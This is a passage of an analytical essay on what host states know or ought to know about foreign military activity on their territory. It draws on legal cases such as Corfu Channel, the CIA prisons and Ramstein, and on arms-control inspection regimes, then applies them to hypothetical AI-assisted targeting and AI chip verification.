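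In Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, two former US officials have since said that in about 2020 the UAE refused Americans access to part of Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi, and that US agencies concluded the country was hosting Chinese military personnel there. The officials would not explain how the agencies reached that conclusion. If they are right, the government was willing to host Chinese military personnel quietly, which makes it harder to believe that nobody in it had any idea about Khalifa.

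The decision to stop work does not show whether the government knew the building was military. A planned $23 billion sale of F-35 fighters, drones and munitions was at risk, so the government would have halted construction whether it had known all along, had just found out, or was sure the building was a warehouse.

### Told a misleading category: the "minor trials" at Maralinga

Britain exploded 12 atomic bombs in Australia between 1952 and 1957. It also carried out about 600 "minor trials", by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's count, most of them at Maralinga, a range in the South Australian desert. These trials went on until 1963. Australia knew that they were taking place, but the word "minor" was misleading.

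The name "minor trials" was accurate about the size of the explosions. Many of the trials tested components, and none was meant to produce a full nuclear explosion. But they did more lasting damage to Maralinga than the bombs did. The Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia (1985) listed plutonium, beryllium and uranium among the materials that the British left on the range. The worst series was Vixen B, between 1960 and 1963. British scientists wanted to know what would happen if the conventional explosives in a nuclear weapon went off by accident, so they set off explosives around plutonium. The blasts threw about 22 kilograms of plutonium into the air at a site called Taranaki, and the wind spread it across the desert, where half of it will still remain in 24,000 years.

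Britain had reason to keep the heading vague, because the nuclear powers were observing a moratorium on tests when Vixen B began, and an experiment with plutonium and high explosive could look like a breach. During these years British officials renamed the minor trials "assessment tests", and later the "Maralinga Experimental Programme".

The Australian government set up the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee in 1955 to check the British tests, and gave it the power to object to a firing. Its chairman from 1957 was Ernest Titterton, a British-born physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs. The royal commission found that the committee had failed in many of its tasks, had at times been deceitful, and had allowed unsafe firings. Titterton dealt personally and informally with the British weapons establishment on the minor trials. The commission concluded that he was prepared to conceal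 information from the Australian government and from his own colleagues on the committee when he thought this would suit Britain and the tests.

Officially, an expert Australian committee had reviewed each test series, but one member decided how much the others heard, so ministers who asked the committee for reassurance were in practice asking him. In 1950, Prime Minister Robert Menzies had also agreed to the first test without consulting his cabinet, so few other people in the government could press for detail.

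The story took about 20 years to come out. Former servicemen began talking to the press in the 1970s. In 1984 Australian government scientists surveyed the site and found far more plutonium-contaminated fragments than a British report of 1968 had suggested. Australia had relied on that report when it released Britain from most of its liability for the range. The royal commission began work the same year, after a government report that, according to a speaker in the House of Commons, had asserted that Australia had never known the tests' true nature (Hansard, 1984). Britain contributed £20 million to a new clean-up in 1993.

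Some of this is in dispute. Roff (2023) asks whether the commission was fair to Titterton in saying that Britain had planted him on Menzies. *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*, a newspaper article from December 1985, highlighted the commission's findings in Britain's favour that radiation protection was well carried out and that servicemen did not receive large doses. It also reported that Britain had offered in the 1960s to clean the range well enough for people to live there permanently, and that the safety committee had declined.

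The clean-up offer would count for more if anyone had considered it besides the committee that had let the contamination happen. That committee was the government's only adviser on the subject, so the government can hardly be said to have turned the offer down. Whether Britain planted Titterton matters less than it may seem, because a single expert with loyalties to both sides could have caused the same problem without anyone arranging it.

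### Not told because it seemed routine: anthrax in South Korea

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a sample of anthrax from the US Army was alive. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah that was supposed to kill the bacteria with radiation before posting them. Dugway had sent samples to laboratories in many American states and several other countries. One had gone to Osan Air Base in South Korea, where US forces were using it to test equipment for detecting biological attacks. The US forces destroyed it and gave precautionary treatment to 22 people who might have been exposed, none of whom fell ill.

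The South Korean government had not known the anthrax sample was in the country. US forces had not told it because the anthrax was recorded as dead, and the rules on dangerous organisms applied to live ones. The parcel had come by commercial courier, but the status-of-forces agreement exempts American military cargo from customs inspection, so no Korean official had cause to open it.

US Forces Korea first said that this was the only time it had brought in such a sample. A joint American and South Korean investigation reported in December 2015 that there had been 15 earlier shipments of anthrax, between 2009 and 2014, all to the Yongsan garrison in the middle of Seoul. The 2015 shipment to Osan had also contained a sample of plague bacteria. The investigators found no danger to the public. They could not establish whether the Osan anthrax had been alive, because the Americans had already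 destroyed it.

Nobody seems to have planned to deceive South Korea. Staff at Dugway believed the labels they put on the shipments, and staff at Osan trusted them. This kind of concealment can last because there is no conspirator who might confess and no cover story that might be disproved. Here it lasted six years, and ended because a laboratory on the other side of the world checked what it had been sent. The false statement that there had been only one shipment is harder to excuse, although it may well have been made in ignorance too, since a command has no reason to keep a list of shipments it does not consider reportable.

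The two governments then changed the rules. US forces must now notify South Korea when they bring in even an inactivated sample, and state what it is, how much there is, what it is for, and who is sending and receiving it. Either side can ask for a joint risk assessment. Notification no longer depends on the sender's opinion that a sample is harmless, which was the flaw in the old rules, but South Korea still has to trust the sender to report the sample.

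### The host knew and the inspectors did not: Germany in the Soviet Union

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, military aircraft or poison gas, and Allied inspectors worked in the country until early 1927 to enforce it. The German army took much of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union. The aircraft company Junkers set up a factory at Fili, near Moscow. From 1925 the army ran a flying school and test centre at Lipetsk, and later added a gas-testing site called Tomka, near the Volga, and a tank school called Kama, near Kazan. German firms built the prototype tanks under the name "tractors".

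The Soviet government was a partner. It wanted German technology and training for the Red Army, and Soviet officers took part at the sites. Each government kept the other's secret, because Germany was breaking a treaty and the Soviet Union was helping to arm a capitalist power while calling on German workers to overthrow it. In Germany, the army's leaders and some ministers knew, but historians still disagree about how much the various cabinets understood.

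A dispute over money between Junkers and the German defence ministry exposed the cooperation. Junkers pressed its claim over its losses at Fili in a memorandum, which reached members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published an account of the cooperation in December 1926. Two weeks later the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described it in the Reichstag, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day.

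The secret came out after about four years, but the programme continued for almost seven more. The Allied inspectors had authority only in Germany, and the Soviet government, the only one that could have let them into Lipetsk, did not want to. They left Germany on schedule at the end of January 1927, and the work in the Soviet Union grew. Kama and Tomka opened after Scheidemann spoke, and Lipetsk went on to train more than a hundred fighter pilots. The sites closed in 1933, after Hitler came to power and relations between the two countries broke down.

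### What would have caught each of them

A host that has not been told about a site has to find it itself, and in open country it depends on passers-by. Even a small weekly chance of discovery adds up if the foreigners stay put. If there is a 2 per cent chance each week that someone sees the camp and reports it, the chance of at least one report is about 70 per cent over 60 weeks of continuous use, but only about 10 per cent if the force is there for five of those weeks. Using a site intermittently, as Israel reportedly did, is a very effective way to hide it.

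Local reports help a host only if it acts on them, though. Iraq received reports from Bedouin for weeks but chose to watch from a distance. Its forces had no safe way to get close, and they had switched off their radars at the request of the same state they were asking for information. A host in this position needs at least one source of information that its ally cannot turn off. Commercial satellite images, such as the Airbus picture of the track in the lake bed, would be a cheap source.

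A false account is easier to test, because it implies things the host can check. A container terminal needs cranes and plenty of flat ground, but it has no obvious need for a deep, covered hole. The host can also compare the account with records that the tenant does not control. At Khalifa, for example, the reported connection to municipal power and water would have gone through an Emirati utility. Better still, the host can keep the right to enter the site. The UAE gave COSCO exclusive control of design and construction, then had to learn of the excavation from the United States, which had its own reasons to want China out of the port. A host that relies on a third state's satellites should ask for the images as well as the conclusions, and send its own engineers to inspect the site.

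Australia knew where the Maralinga trials were and roughly when they would happen, so patrols and satellites would not have helped. It needed to ask how many kilograms of plutonium would be on the range before the firing and how many could be collected afterwards. A quantity is much harder to misrepresent than a label like "minor", which can mean almost anything. An official who writes "two kilograms, none recovered" has either disclosed the problem or told a lie that a survey can expose. The host also needs more than one person who can understand the answer, and they should report to ministers separately.

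Routine omissions call for random checks, since neither side knows what to look for. If Korean customs officers had been allowed to open one in ten American scientific parcels, chosen at random, they would have had about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 16 anthrax shipments between 2009 and 2015. They could have identified the anthrax without a laboratory, because it was named in the paperwork. Random checks work less well when the contents look ordinary. Nobody opening a rack of rented servers in the Netherlands would have recognised the recordings of Palestinian phone calls that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping on Microsoft's cloud.

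When the host is a willing partner, other states have to look for what is missing in the country that runs the programme. The Allied inspectors could have asked where German pilots went when they resigned from the army for a season, or why a company with no legal market for warplanes had a factory outside Moscow. But they had no power to investigate outside Germany. A treaty that limits what a state may build therefore has to cover what it builds abroad, and the states likely to host the work have to sign it too.

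## What a host state ought to have known

Constructive knowledge means that a court treats a state as knowing what it ought to have known, usually because the warning signs were plain and somebody in authority could have followed them up. Chosen ignorance, like Eske Brun's about the bombers over Greenland, is then no defence. If it were, every host government would have a good reason not to ask about foreign programmes, because it could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

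The rule changes what a government's lawyers should advise. Suppose newspapers report that an ally is mistreating prisoners at a site, and the ally offers to brief a minister about it. If only actual knowledge counts, the minister should decline, because only the briefing could make the government liable. If constructive knowledge counts too, the newspaper reports have already put the government at risk of liability, and the minister may as well attend and try to stop the abuse.

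Hosts can fairly object that courts judge with hindsight. A judge knows which of a thousand reports turned out to be true, but officials had to assess them all without knowing that. What a state ought to have known therefore has to depend on what it could see and how hard it could reasonably have looked.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off the Greek island of Corfu. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, had to decide whether Albania was responsible when nobody could prove who had laid the mines.

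Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, which sailed a few days before the explosions. The judges thought this evidence too weak for such a grave charge. Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

The judges held that a state's control over its land and waters does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But other states can ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It must, up to a point, give details of how it used its means of inquiry. Its control also keeps the victim from collecting direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the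 inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Albania's own behaviour was part of the evidence against it. It had guarded the channel so closely that its coastal forces fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. Yet when the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not the mines, and opened no investigation.

The court also examined what a lookout could have seen. Its naval experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the ships within about 500 metres of the shore. In January 1949 the experts tested whether lookouts would have noticed, using a blacked-out motor vessel on a moonless night. Observers at one lookout post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it at up to about 1,900 metres. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible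 because it had not warned shipping.

The court inferred from indirect evidence that Albania actually knew of the minelaying. Albania's vigilance counted heavily against it, which is awkward, because the same reasoning would make it harder to condemn a state with no lookouts. Iraq, which had switched off its radars at American request, could plausibly deny that it knew about the Israelis when they first landed in its western desert. It would find it harder to explain the weeks after Bedouin began to report them, because the duty to account for its inquiries would then apply.

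### Helping another state to break the law

A state that hosts a foreign base usually knows whose forces are there, and the legal question is whether it helped them do something unlawful. The main rule is Article 16 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up. A state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and if the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

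Moynihan (2016), writing for the think tank Chatham House, gives examples of host states that the rule might cover. Some let forces cross their airspace or territory to invade Iraq in 2003, some helped the United States move and question terrorism suspects, and some allegedly assisted American drone strikes in countries such as Yemen and Pakistan.

The commission's commentary makes the rule narrower than its wording suggests. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which runs a database on reparations, the commentary requires the assisting state to intend the wrongful act to happen. The state's help must also contribute significantly to the act, but need not be essential to it.

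On that reading, few hosts would be liable, because a government that lends an airfield to an ally usually wants the ally's protection and may well regret an unlawful strike. There is a reasonable case for this narrow rule, since allies share fuel, airspace and data every day and could not vouch for every use. But it still gives hosts a reason not to ask how their help is used. In a case about a secret prison in Poland, Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, argued to the European Court of Human Rights that constructive knowledge, meaning what a state ought to have known, should be enough under Article 16. The judges decided the case under the court's own, broader rule.

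### The secret prison in Poland

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. One suspect was Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi whom the United States suspects of helping to bomb the warship USS Cole in 2000. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that the CIA had held him for six months at Stare Kiejkuty, a Polish intelligence training base. An interrogator there staged mock executions with a handgun and a power drill.

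Al-Nashiri could not testify because he was in Guantánamo, where American secrecy rules barred him from speaking publicly about his torture. He also could not have said which country he had been in, because the CIA had blindfolded him on its flights. Polish border records did not list prisoners. The Polish government would neither confirm nor deny the facts, and it withheld its files because a criminal investigation was under way.

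The judges promised to keep sensitive papers confidential and held a closed hearing. Poland's representatives brought an extract from the files and offered to let the judges read it on the spot, provided they handed it back. The judges refused these terms. They held that a state cannot rely on its own secrecy laws to withhold evidence from them, and that Poland had broken its duty to cooperate with the court.

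Poland's silence made the case easier to prove. The court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but strong and consistent inferences can meet that standard. It may also expect the authorities to explain events that lie largely within their own knowledge, and draw conclusions against them if they do not. In the Corfu case, the judges declined to shift the burden of proof merely because Albania controlled its waters. The human rights judges came closer to shifting it, but they had more reason to because Poland withheld relevant files.

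The judges first had to establish that al-Nashiri had been in Poland at all. CIA papers showed that he had left another secret prison, which experts placed in Bangkok, on 4 December 2002. A plane under contract to the CIA left Bangkok that day and landed the next afternoon at Szymany, a small airport less than an hour's drive from Stare Kiejkuty. Polish border guards recorded eight passengers on arrival and none on departure. Experts who had studied the flight closely found no explanation for it other than his transfer to Poland, and the government offered no alternative.

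Most of the evidence of Polish knowledge came from the airport. Before each landing, the border guard's headquarters or military intelligence telephoned to say that an American aircraft was coming. Airport staff had to stay in the terminal while vans with tinted windows and number plates from the army unit at Stare Kiejkuty met the plane at the far end of the runway. The next day somebody paid the landing fee in cash, at several times the normal rate. For at least four of the six flights, the CIA's contractor had filed false flight plans, and Polish air traffic controllers guided the planes in anyway. A Polish senator also testified that the base had ordered a metal cage large enough for a grown man, to which a portable toilet could be added.

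Some of this evidence was second-hand. The senator and other witnesses had heard from confidential sources of an agreement between Polish intelligence and the CIA, and the senator described a draft with instructions for what to do if a prisoner died. The court did not decide whether this agreement existed, but considered it "inconceivable" that the operation could have gone ahead without some prior arrangement. The flight records and the airport manager's first-hand account are firmer, and they show that several Polish agencies took part.

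The court concluded from these facts that Poland knew what the CIA was using the airport and the base for. It accepted the experts' view that Polish officials had not necessarily known the details of the interrogations. But there were already many public reports of abuse in American custody, so Poland ought to have known that the prisoners faced a serious risk of ill-treatment.

The judges tried to avoid hindsight by counting only what Poland knew or should have known at or close to the time. CIA papers released in 2009 could help show what had happened, but not what Poland should have foreseen. The judges did not apply this rule entirely consistently, because they cited a resolution by European parliamentarians on American detention practices dated 26 June 2003, almost three weeks after the CIA flew al-Nashiri out of Poland. Their conclusion does not depend on the resolution, however, because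 human rights groups and newspapers had been reporting abuses since 2002.

Under the court's rule, a state is responsible for what foreign officials do on its territory if its own authorities acquiesce or connive in it. The host need not have wanted anyone to suffer, so the rule is much easier to satisfy than Article 16 as interpreted in the commentary.

### Romania and Lithuania

On 31 May 2018 the same court decided two more cases. It found that Romania had hosted a CIA prison from September 2003 to November 2005, according to the court's press release, and in *Abu Zubaydah v. Lithuania* it found that Lithuania had hosted one from February 2005 to March 2006. The Human Rights Monitoring Institute, a Lithuanian group, noted that Lithuanian officials had helped to buy the riding academy that became the prison.

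Lithuania and Romania, unlike Poland, disputed the facts. According to News Sniffer's archived press report *Lithuania and Romania Complicit in C.I.A. Prisons, European Court Says*, they argued that there was too little evidence that the prisoners had been on their soil or that the authorities had known. Romania's parliament had investigated the allegations and rejected them in 2007, according to Romania Insider's *European Human Rights Court*. The Lithuanian government produced testimony from about 40 witnesses, whom the European Court of Human Rights identified only by letters and numbers. The judges could compare these accounts with parliamentary inquiries, site inspections and expert evidence, and they ruled against both governments.

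The court also went further with Lithuania than it had with Poland. It found that Lithuania had "actual knowledge" of the prison and knew it was exposing the prisoners to a serious risk, according to a case summary by the Human Rights Law Centre in Australia. It reached a similar conclusion about Romania. Timing probably explains part of the difference. In November 2005 the Washington Post reported on CIA prisons in eastern Europe, and the Lithuanian prison stayed open for more than four months after that. By then Lithuania would have found it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

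Al-Nashiri later brought his own case against Lithuania. In *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania*, decided on 7 July 2026, the European Court of Human Rights reused the 2018 findings on what Lithuania had known. The court could not examine his complaints of torture and unlawful detention because a UN working group had already dealt with them. But it found that Lithuania had violated his right to family life and had let the CIA remove him despite the risk of a grossly unfair trial and a death sentence. Twenty years after he left Lithuania, the court ordered the country to seek American assurances that he would not be sentenced to death.

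### Ramstein and people killed far away

The CIA held its prisoners on the host's soil, but a foreign base can also endanger people thousands of kilometres away. In August 2012, a US drone strike killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family in the Yemeni village of Khashamer, according to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*. Signals for controlling American drones over Yemen pass through Ramstein, a US air base in south-western Germany. The United States could not control the drones in real time without these signals, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* by ECCHR, the Berlin human rights group whose lawyer represented the family.

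The relatives sued the German government in 2014 to stop the United States using Ramstein for unlawful strikes. In 2019 an appeal court in Münster agreed that Germany had a duty to protect people at risk from drone missions conducted through the base. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling a year later because it thought the government's diplomatic steps were sufficient. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025.

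The constitutional judges accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the central principles of the law of war, even abroad, as JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025) reported. This mandate becomes a concrete duty only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, as translated in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025).

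The court did not find a danger of systematic violation. The German broadcaster DW reported that it could not establish that the Americans had used unjustifiable criteria to distinguish military targets from civilians. Accounts differ on whether the court found a sufficient connection to Germany. DW reported that it found none, while osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reported that the court left Germany's responsibility open because there was no serious danger of systematic violations. The second account seems more likely, since the lack of either condition was enough for the case to fail. If so, a future claimant can still argue that a relay station built with German approval, as the relatives say this one was, is a sufficient connection.

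The relatives' lawyers criticised the court for not taking a clear position on international law. According to Security.Table's *Ramstein proceedings* (2025), one of them, Andreas Schüller, did welcome German courts' new ability to review such violations, but said the hurdles were high. *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025), a commentary on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, noted that the court had never before recognised a possible duty to protect people in a wholly foreign situation. It criticised the judges for missing the chance to subject the government's view of international law to real judicial control.

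There are good reasons to require a pattern of violations. A host can infer little about the next strike from one mistaken strike, and judges who reviewed every mission that used a base would in effect be running foreign policy. But the relatives could prove only that a strike had killed members of their family, and evidence of a pattern would be mostly in American files. In the Corfu case the judges relaxed the rules of evidence for a victim in this position, and the German court could reasonably have done something similar.

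It is too early to know how much the new duty will matter in practice. When the same court later dismissed a complaint about German arms exports to Israel, a critic on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, wrote that the court had passed up a chance to test the Ramstein criteria.

### An ally's assurance: Diego Garcia

A government worried about what an ally is doing on its territory can ask the ally for an assurance. In December 2005 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told parliament that "careful research by officials" had not identified any American rendition flights through British territory, according to his successor's statement, reproduced in BBC News' *In full* (2008). Rendition here means moving a prisoner between countries outside any legal process.

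In February 2008 that successor, David Miliband, had to apologise because two American planes on rendition flights had refuelled on Diego Garcia in 2002, despite "earlier explicit assurances" to the contrary. Miliband blamed an error in the American search of records, according to JURIST's *CIA rendition flights refueled on UK Indian Ocean island* (2008). The Independent's *Miliband apologises over rendition flights* reported that the Americans had told the British government about the flights only the week before.

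Britain had little information of its own. Carey (2008) wrote in *The truth about rendition* that three or four British police officers were on the island at any one time, among some 3,500 American military personnel and civilian workers, and that the police were not gathering evidence about the flights. British and American officers were supposed to tell each other about routine aircraft movements, so Britain may have had a record of the landings, but that record would not have shown who was on board.

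If Miliband's explanation is right, the assurance was false even though nobody lied. Such an assurance is only as reliable as the search behind it. Suppose a host thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its ally has misused a base, and that a search of the ally's records would have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the misuse. If the ally honestly reports that it found nothing, the chance of misuse is still about 7 per cent. A second search of the same records would reduce that chance only slightly if the flights were never recorded properly.

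Miliband then sent Washington a list of specific flights and asked about those. This was better than asking a general question, because American officials had to check each flight. The Americans replied that there had been no other cases. Amnesty International UK objected that the British government was settling for vague assurances and narrow definitions of rendition. According to a submission printed in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Human Rights Annual Report 2008*, the government had not properly investigated the flights, or allegations that the Americans had held prisoners on the island or on ships nearby.

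An assurance should probably excuse a host that has no particular reason to doubt it. It should count for much less if credible reports contradicted it and the host could have checked but did not.

### What the tests would require for AI-assisted targeting

None of these judgments dealt with AI-assisted targeting, so applying them to it is conjecture. In a hypothetical case, a foreign military runs an AI model in a data centre on the host's territory. The model sorts intercepted calls and drone images and ranks people in a third country as possible targets. A strike kills a family, and the survivors blame the host.

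Under the Corfu judgment, the host's control of the ground beneath the data centre would not by itself prove that the government knew about the targeting. The survivors would need to show that an official would have noticed it in the normal course of work, as lookouts on the Albanian coast would have noticed the minelaying. An electricity company can see how much power the building uses, and a customs officer may see the chips arrive, but neither would see the targets. Unless the host's own staff worked with the system, it would be hard to infer that the government knew. But if newspapers later described the system and the government made no inquiries, a court might count that against it, much as Albania's silence about the mines counted against Albania.

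Article 16 would be harder for the survivors to use. Choosing targets is lawful in war if the attacker follows the rules, so the host would have to know about the circumstances that made these strikes unlawful. On the commentary's reading, the host would also have to intend the strikes.

The secret-prison judgments would be more useful for showing what a host ought to have known, because the European judges treated credible public reports as a warning that a host cannot ignore. But those cases concerned people whom foreign officials had held on the host's territory. The judges might well decide that a family killed in its own village, outside that territory, was also outside the host's jurisdiction.

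The Ramstein test fits best because it was designed for victims abroad. A computer that ranks targets arguably contributes more to a strike than an antenna that relays the pilot's commands. However, the test requires a connection to the state's authority, not just its territory, so the survivors would probably need to show something like a permit, an agreement or the involvement of officials.

A systematic danger could be easier to show for a model than for human analysts, because the same software assesses everyone. If it wrongly marks as targets 2% of the people who are not legitimate targets, and it assesses 5,000 such people, it will wrongly mark about 100 of them. The host could foresee this without examining any strikes. A wrong mark is not in itself a violation, since officers may catch it before anyone fires, and the law of war allows for honest mistakes made after proper precautions.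 But if the host knew the error rate and knew officers were approving names within seconds, it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

To meet these tests, a host would therefore have to ask how often the model was wrong, what data the military had tested it on, and how often the reviewing officers rejected its suggestions. Without those figures, an assurance that a human approves every target would be worth little more than the one Britain received about Diego Garcia. The sending state may refuse on grounds of secrecy, and a small host may have nobody who can judge the answers. The Corfu judgment makes some allowance for this, because the test is only what a state did with the means of inquiry it had. But even a small state can put its questions in writing and repeat them whenever the military replaces the model.

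## Access: who may enter a foreign-run site

The obvious way for a host state to check a foreign military's answers to its written questions is to send someone onto the site, but most base agreements make that difficult. German officials can enter the bases but not their classified areas, and members of Japan's parliament have to apply two weeks before a visit.

Arms-control treaties have gone much further in granting access. A state that gives up a weapon has to convince its rivals that it is not keeping any on an ally's territory, so negotiators worked out how outsiders could inspect one state's forces on another state's soil. They wrote the rules mainly to reassure adversaries, and the host sometimes benefits less from an inspection than the adversary does.

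### Soviet inspectors at American missile bases

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had stationed such missiles, or prepared sites for them, in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. None of these five countries was a party to the treaty, and Soviet inspectors needed their consent to enter. Three days after the treaty, the United States therefore signed a separate agreement with all of them. The text is in the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*.

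The United States declared the sites to the Soviet Union and remained "fully responsible" to it for the inspections. When the Soviets announced a visit, the Americans had to tell the host at once and pass on the inspectors' names and flight plan, but they did not have to tell the host which site until an hour before the team left the airport. The host then had to help get the team there within nine hours of the Soviets naming the site. The host could object in advance to individual inspectors, but only if they had committed a crime or been expelled.

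In return, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment alongside the Americans, choose the route to the site, nominate one or more of the escorts, and ask for a briefing after the inspection. The escort was probably worth more than the briefing, because an escort could see what the Soviet inspectors saw, while the briefing came from the Americans, whose compliance was being checked.

A Soviet officer had a treaty right to inspect an American missile base in Italy, while an Italian official could go along as an escort. Because the inspections required the host states' signatures, the hosts also secured a promise that the United States would not change the inspection rules in ways that affected them without their express agreement. The Soviet Union needed similar arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had missiles.

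### Tanks, doors and joint escorts

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) gave host states a larger role. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990 to limit tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists copy) distinguishes the "host" state from the "stationing" state, which has forces on the host's territory.

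Each state declared the units and storage sites that held its own equipment, including those abroad. An inspecting state had to notify the host and the stationing state at the same time, at least 36 hours before its team arrived. At a site with only the stationing state's equipment, that state took charge of the visit, but the escort team still had to include people from the host unless the two governments agreed otherwise. The host was therefore represented by default, whereas under the 1987 agreement it had to nominate someone.

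After the first few years, a state had to accept inspections each year at up to 15 per cent of its declared units and sites. If inspectors chose at random, any one site would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one visit in five years. Inspectors could also name an area of up to 65 square kilometres that contained no declared site and search it. This mattered because a state that wanted to hide tanks was unlikely to put them at a declared site.

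The negotiators protected secrets partly by relying on the size of the weapons. Inspectors could enter any space where the listed equipment was routinely present, but escorts could keep them out of a building whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, which are too narrow for a tank. Inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter from outside and, if the escorts would not let them enter, could ask for any listed equipment inside to be brought out.

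These rules let an army keep much of its legitimate work secret without making it much easier to hide a tank. They would be useless for finding AI chips, which can be carried through an ordinary door in a box.

The protocol gave each state the right to inspect "on the territory of other States Parties", including up to five inspections a year of any one member of its own alliance. Under that wording, Italy could have inspected American units in Germany but not those in Italy, where it could only send an escort when another state came to inspect.

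A later version of the treaty would have strengthened the host's position. The text published by the OSCE, Europe's main security organisation, would have allowed foreign equipment only with the host's explicit advance consent or on another legal basis, such as a UN Security Council resolution. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew forces it had promised to remove from other countries, which Russia never did. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) dates the treaty's end to a Russian withdrawal in 2007.

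### The "Host State" in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members for compliance. Members must declare their own weapons and facilities, and Article III also requires them to report chemical weapons that another state keeps on their territory. A similar rule for nuclear weapons would have given Prime Minister Hansen a legal reason to ask whether any had reached Thule.

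The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* covers inspections of one member's facility on another's territory. The OPCW must notify both states at the same time. The state that runs the facility has the rights and duties of the inspected party, while the host must admit the inspectors, keep them safe and help them reach the site. Either state can reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection.

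The convention also covers sites that a non-member controls on a member's territory. The host then takes on both sets of duties and must do everything necessary to get the inspectors in, or show that it tried. Iraq is a member, while Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it. If another state had requested an inspection of the Israeli outpost in the Iraqi desert over suspected chemical weapons, Iraq would have had to try to get the inspectors in.

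The host learns less here than it did under the CFE treaty. The inspected state may send its own people to accompany the inspectors, but the rules give the host no equivalent right. When another member state requests an inspection, the preliminary report goes to that state, the inspected state and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. A host without a seat on the council must wait for the final report, which goes to all member states.

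The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, lets a host start an inspection itself, which none of the other arrangements does. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows a member to request an inspection of any location in another member's territory or "under the jurisdiction or control" of another member. A foreign base on the host's own soil could well fit the second description.

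### How a challenge inspection works

A challenge inspection is one that a treaty member requests because it suspects another member of cheating. Routine inspections go to declared sites, which a state has reported under the treaty, but a challenge inspection can go anywhere, including undeclared sites, which the state should have reported and did not.

The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and to the OPCW's director-general. The request must include the suspected breach, the evidence behind the concern and the location. The inspection goes ahead unless the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, which it may do only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

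*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the deadlines. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It may object to the accuser's proposed boundary for the site and suggest a wider one, but it must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can then argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours. In any case, the inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing, and they can stay for up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more.

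With 12 hours' notice, a state could therefore have up to five days to clean up. To limit this, within 12 hours of the team's arrival the state must start recording vehicles leaving the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can film the exits, search departing vehicles, and sample air, soil and waste water from a strip outside it. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This gap is tolerable for chemical weapons, which are bulky and tend to leave residues, but an employee could carry an AI model's weights out in a bag.

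The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The report must assess how much access the inspectors got, so a state cannot hide that it obstructed them.

### Covering things up and still answering the question

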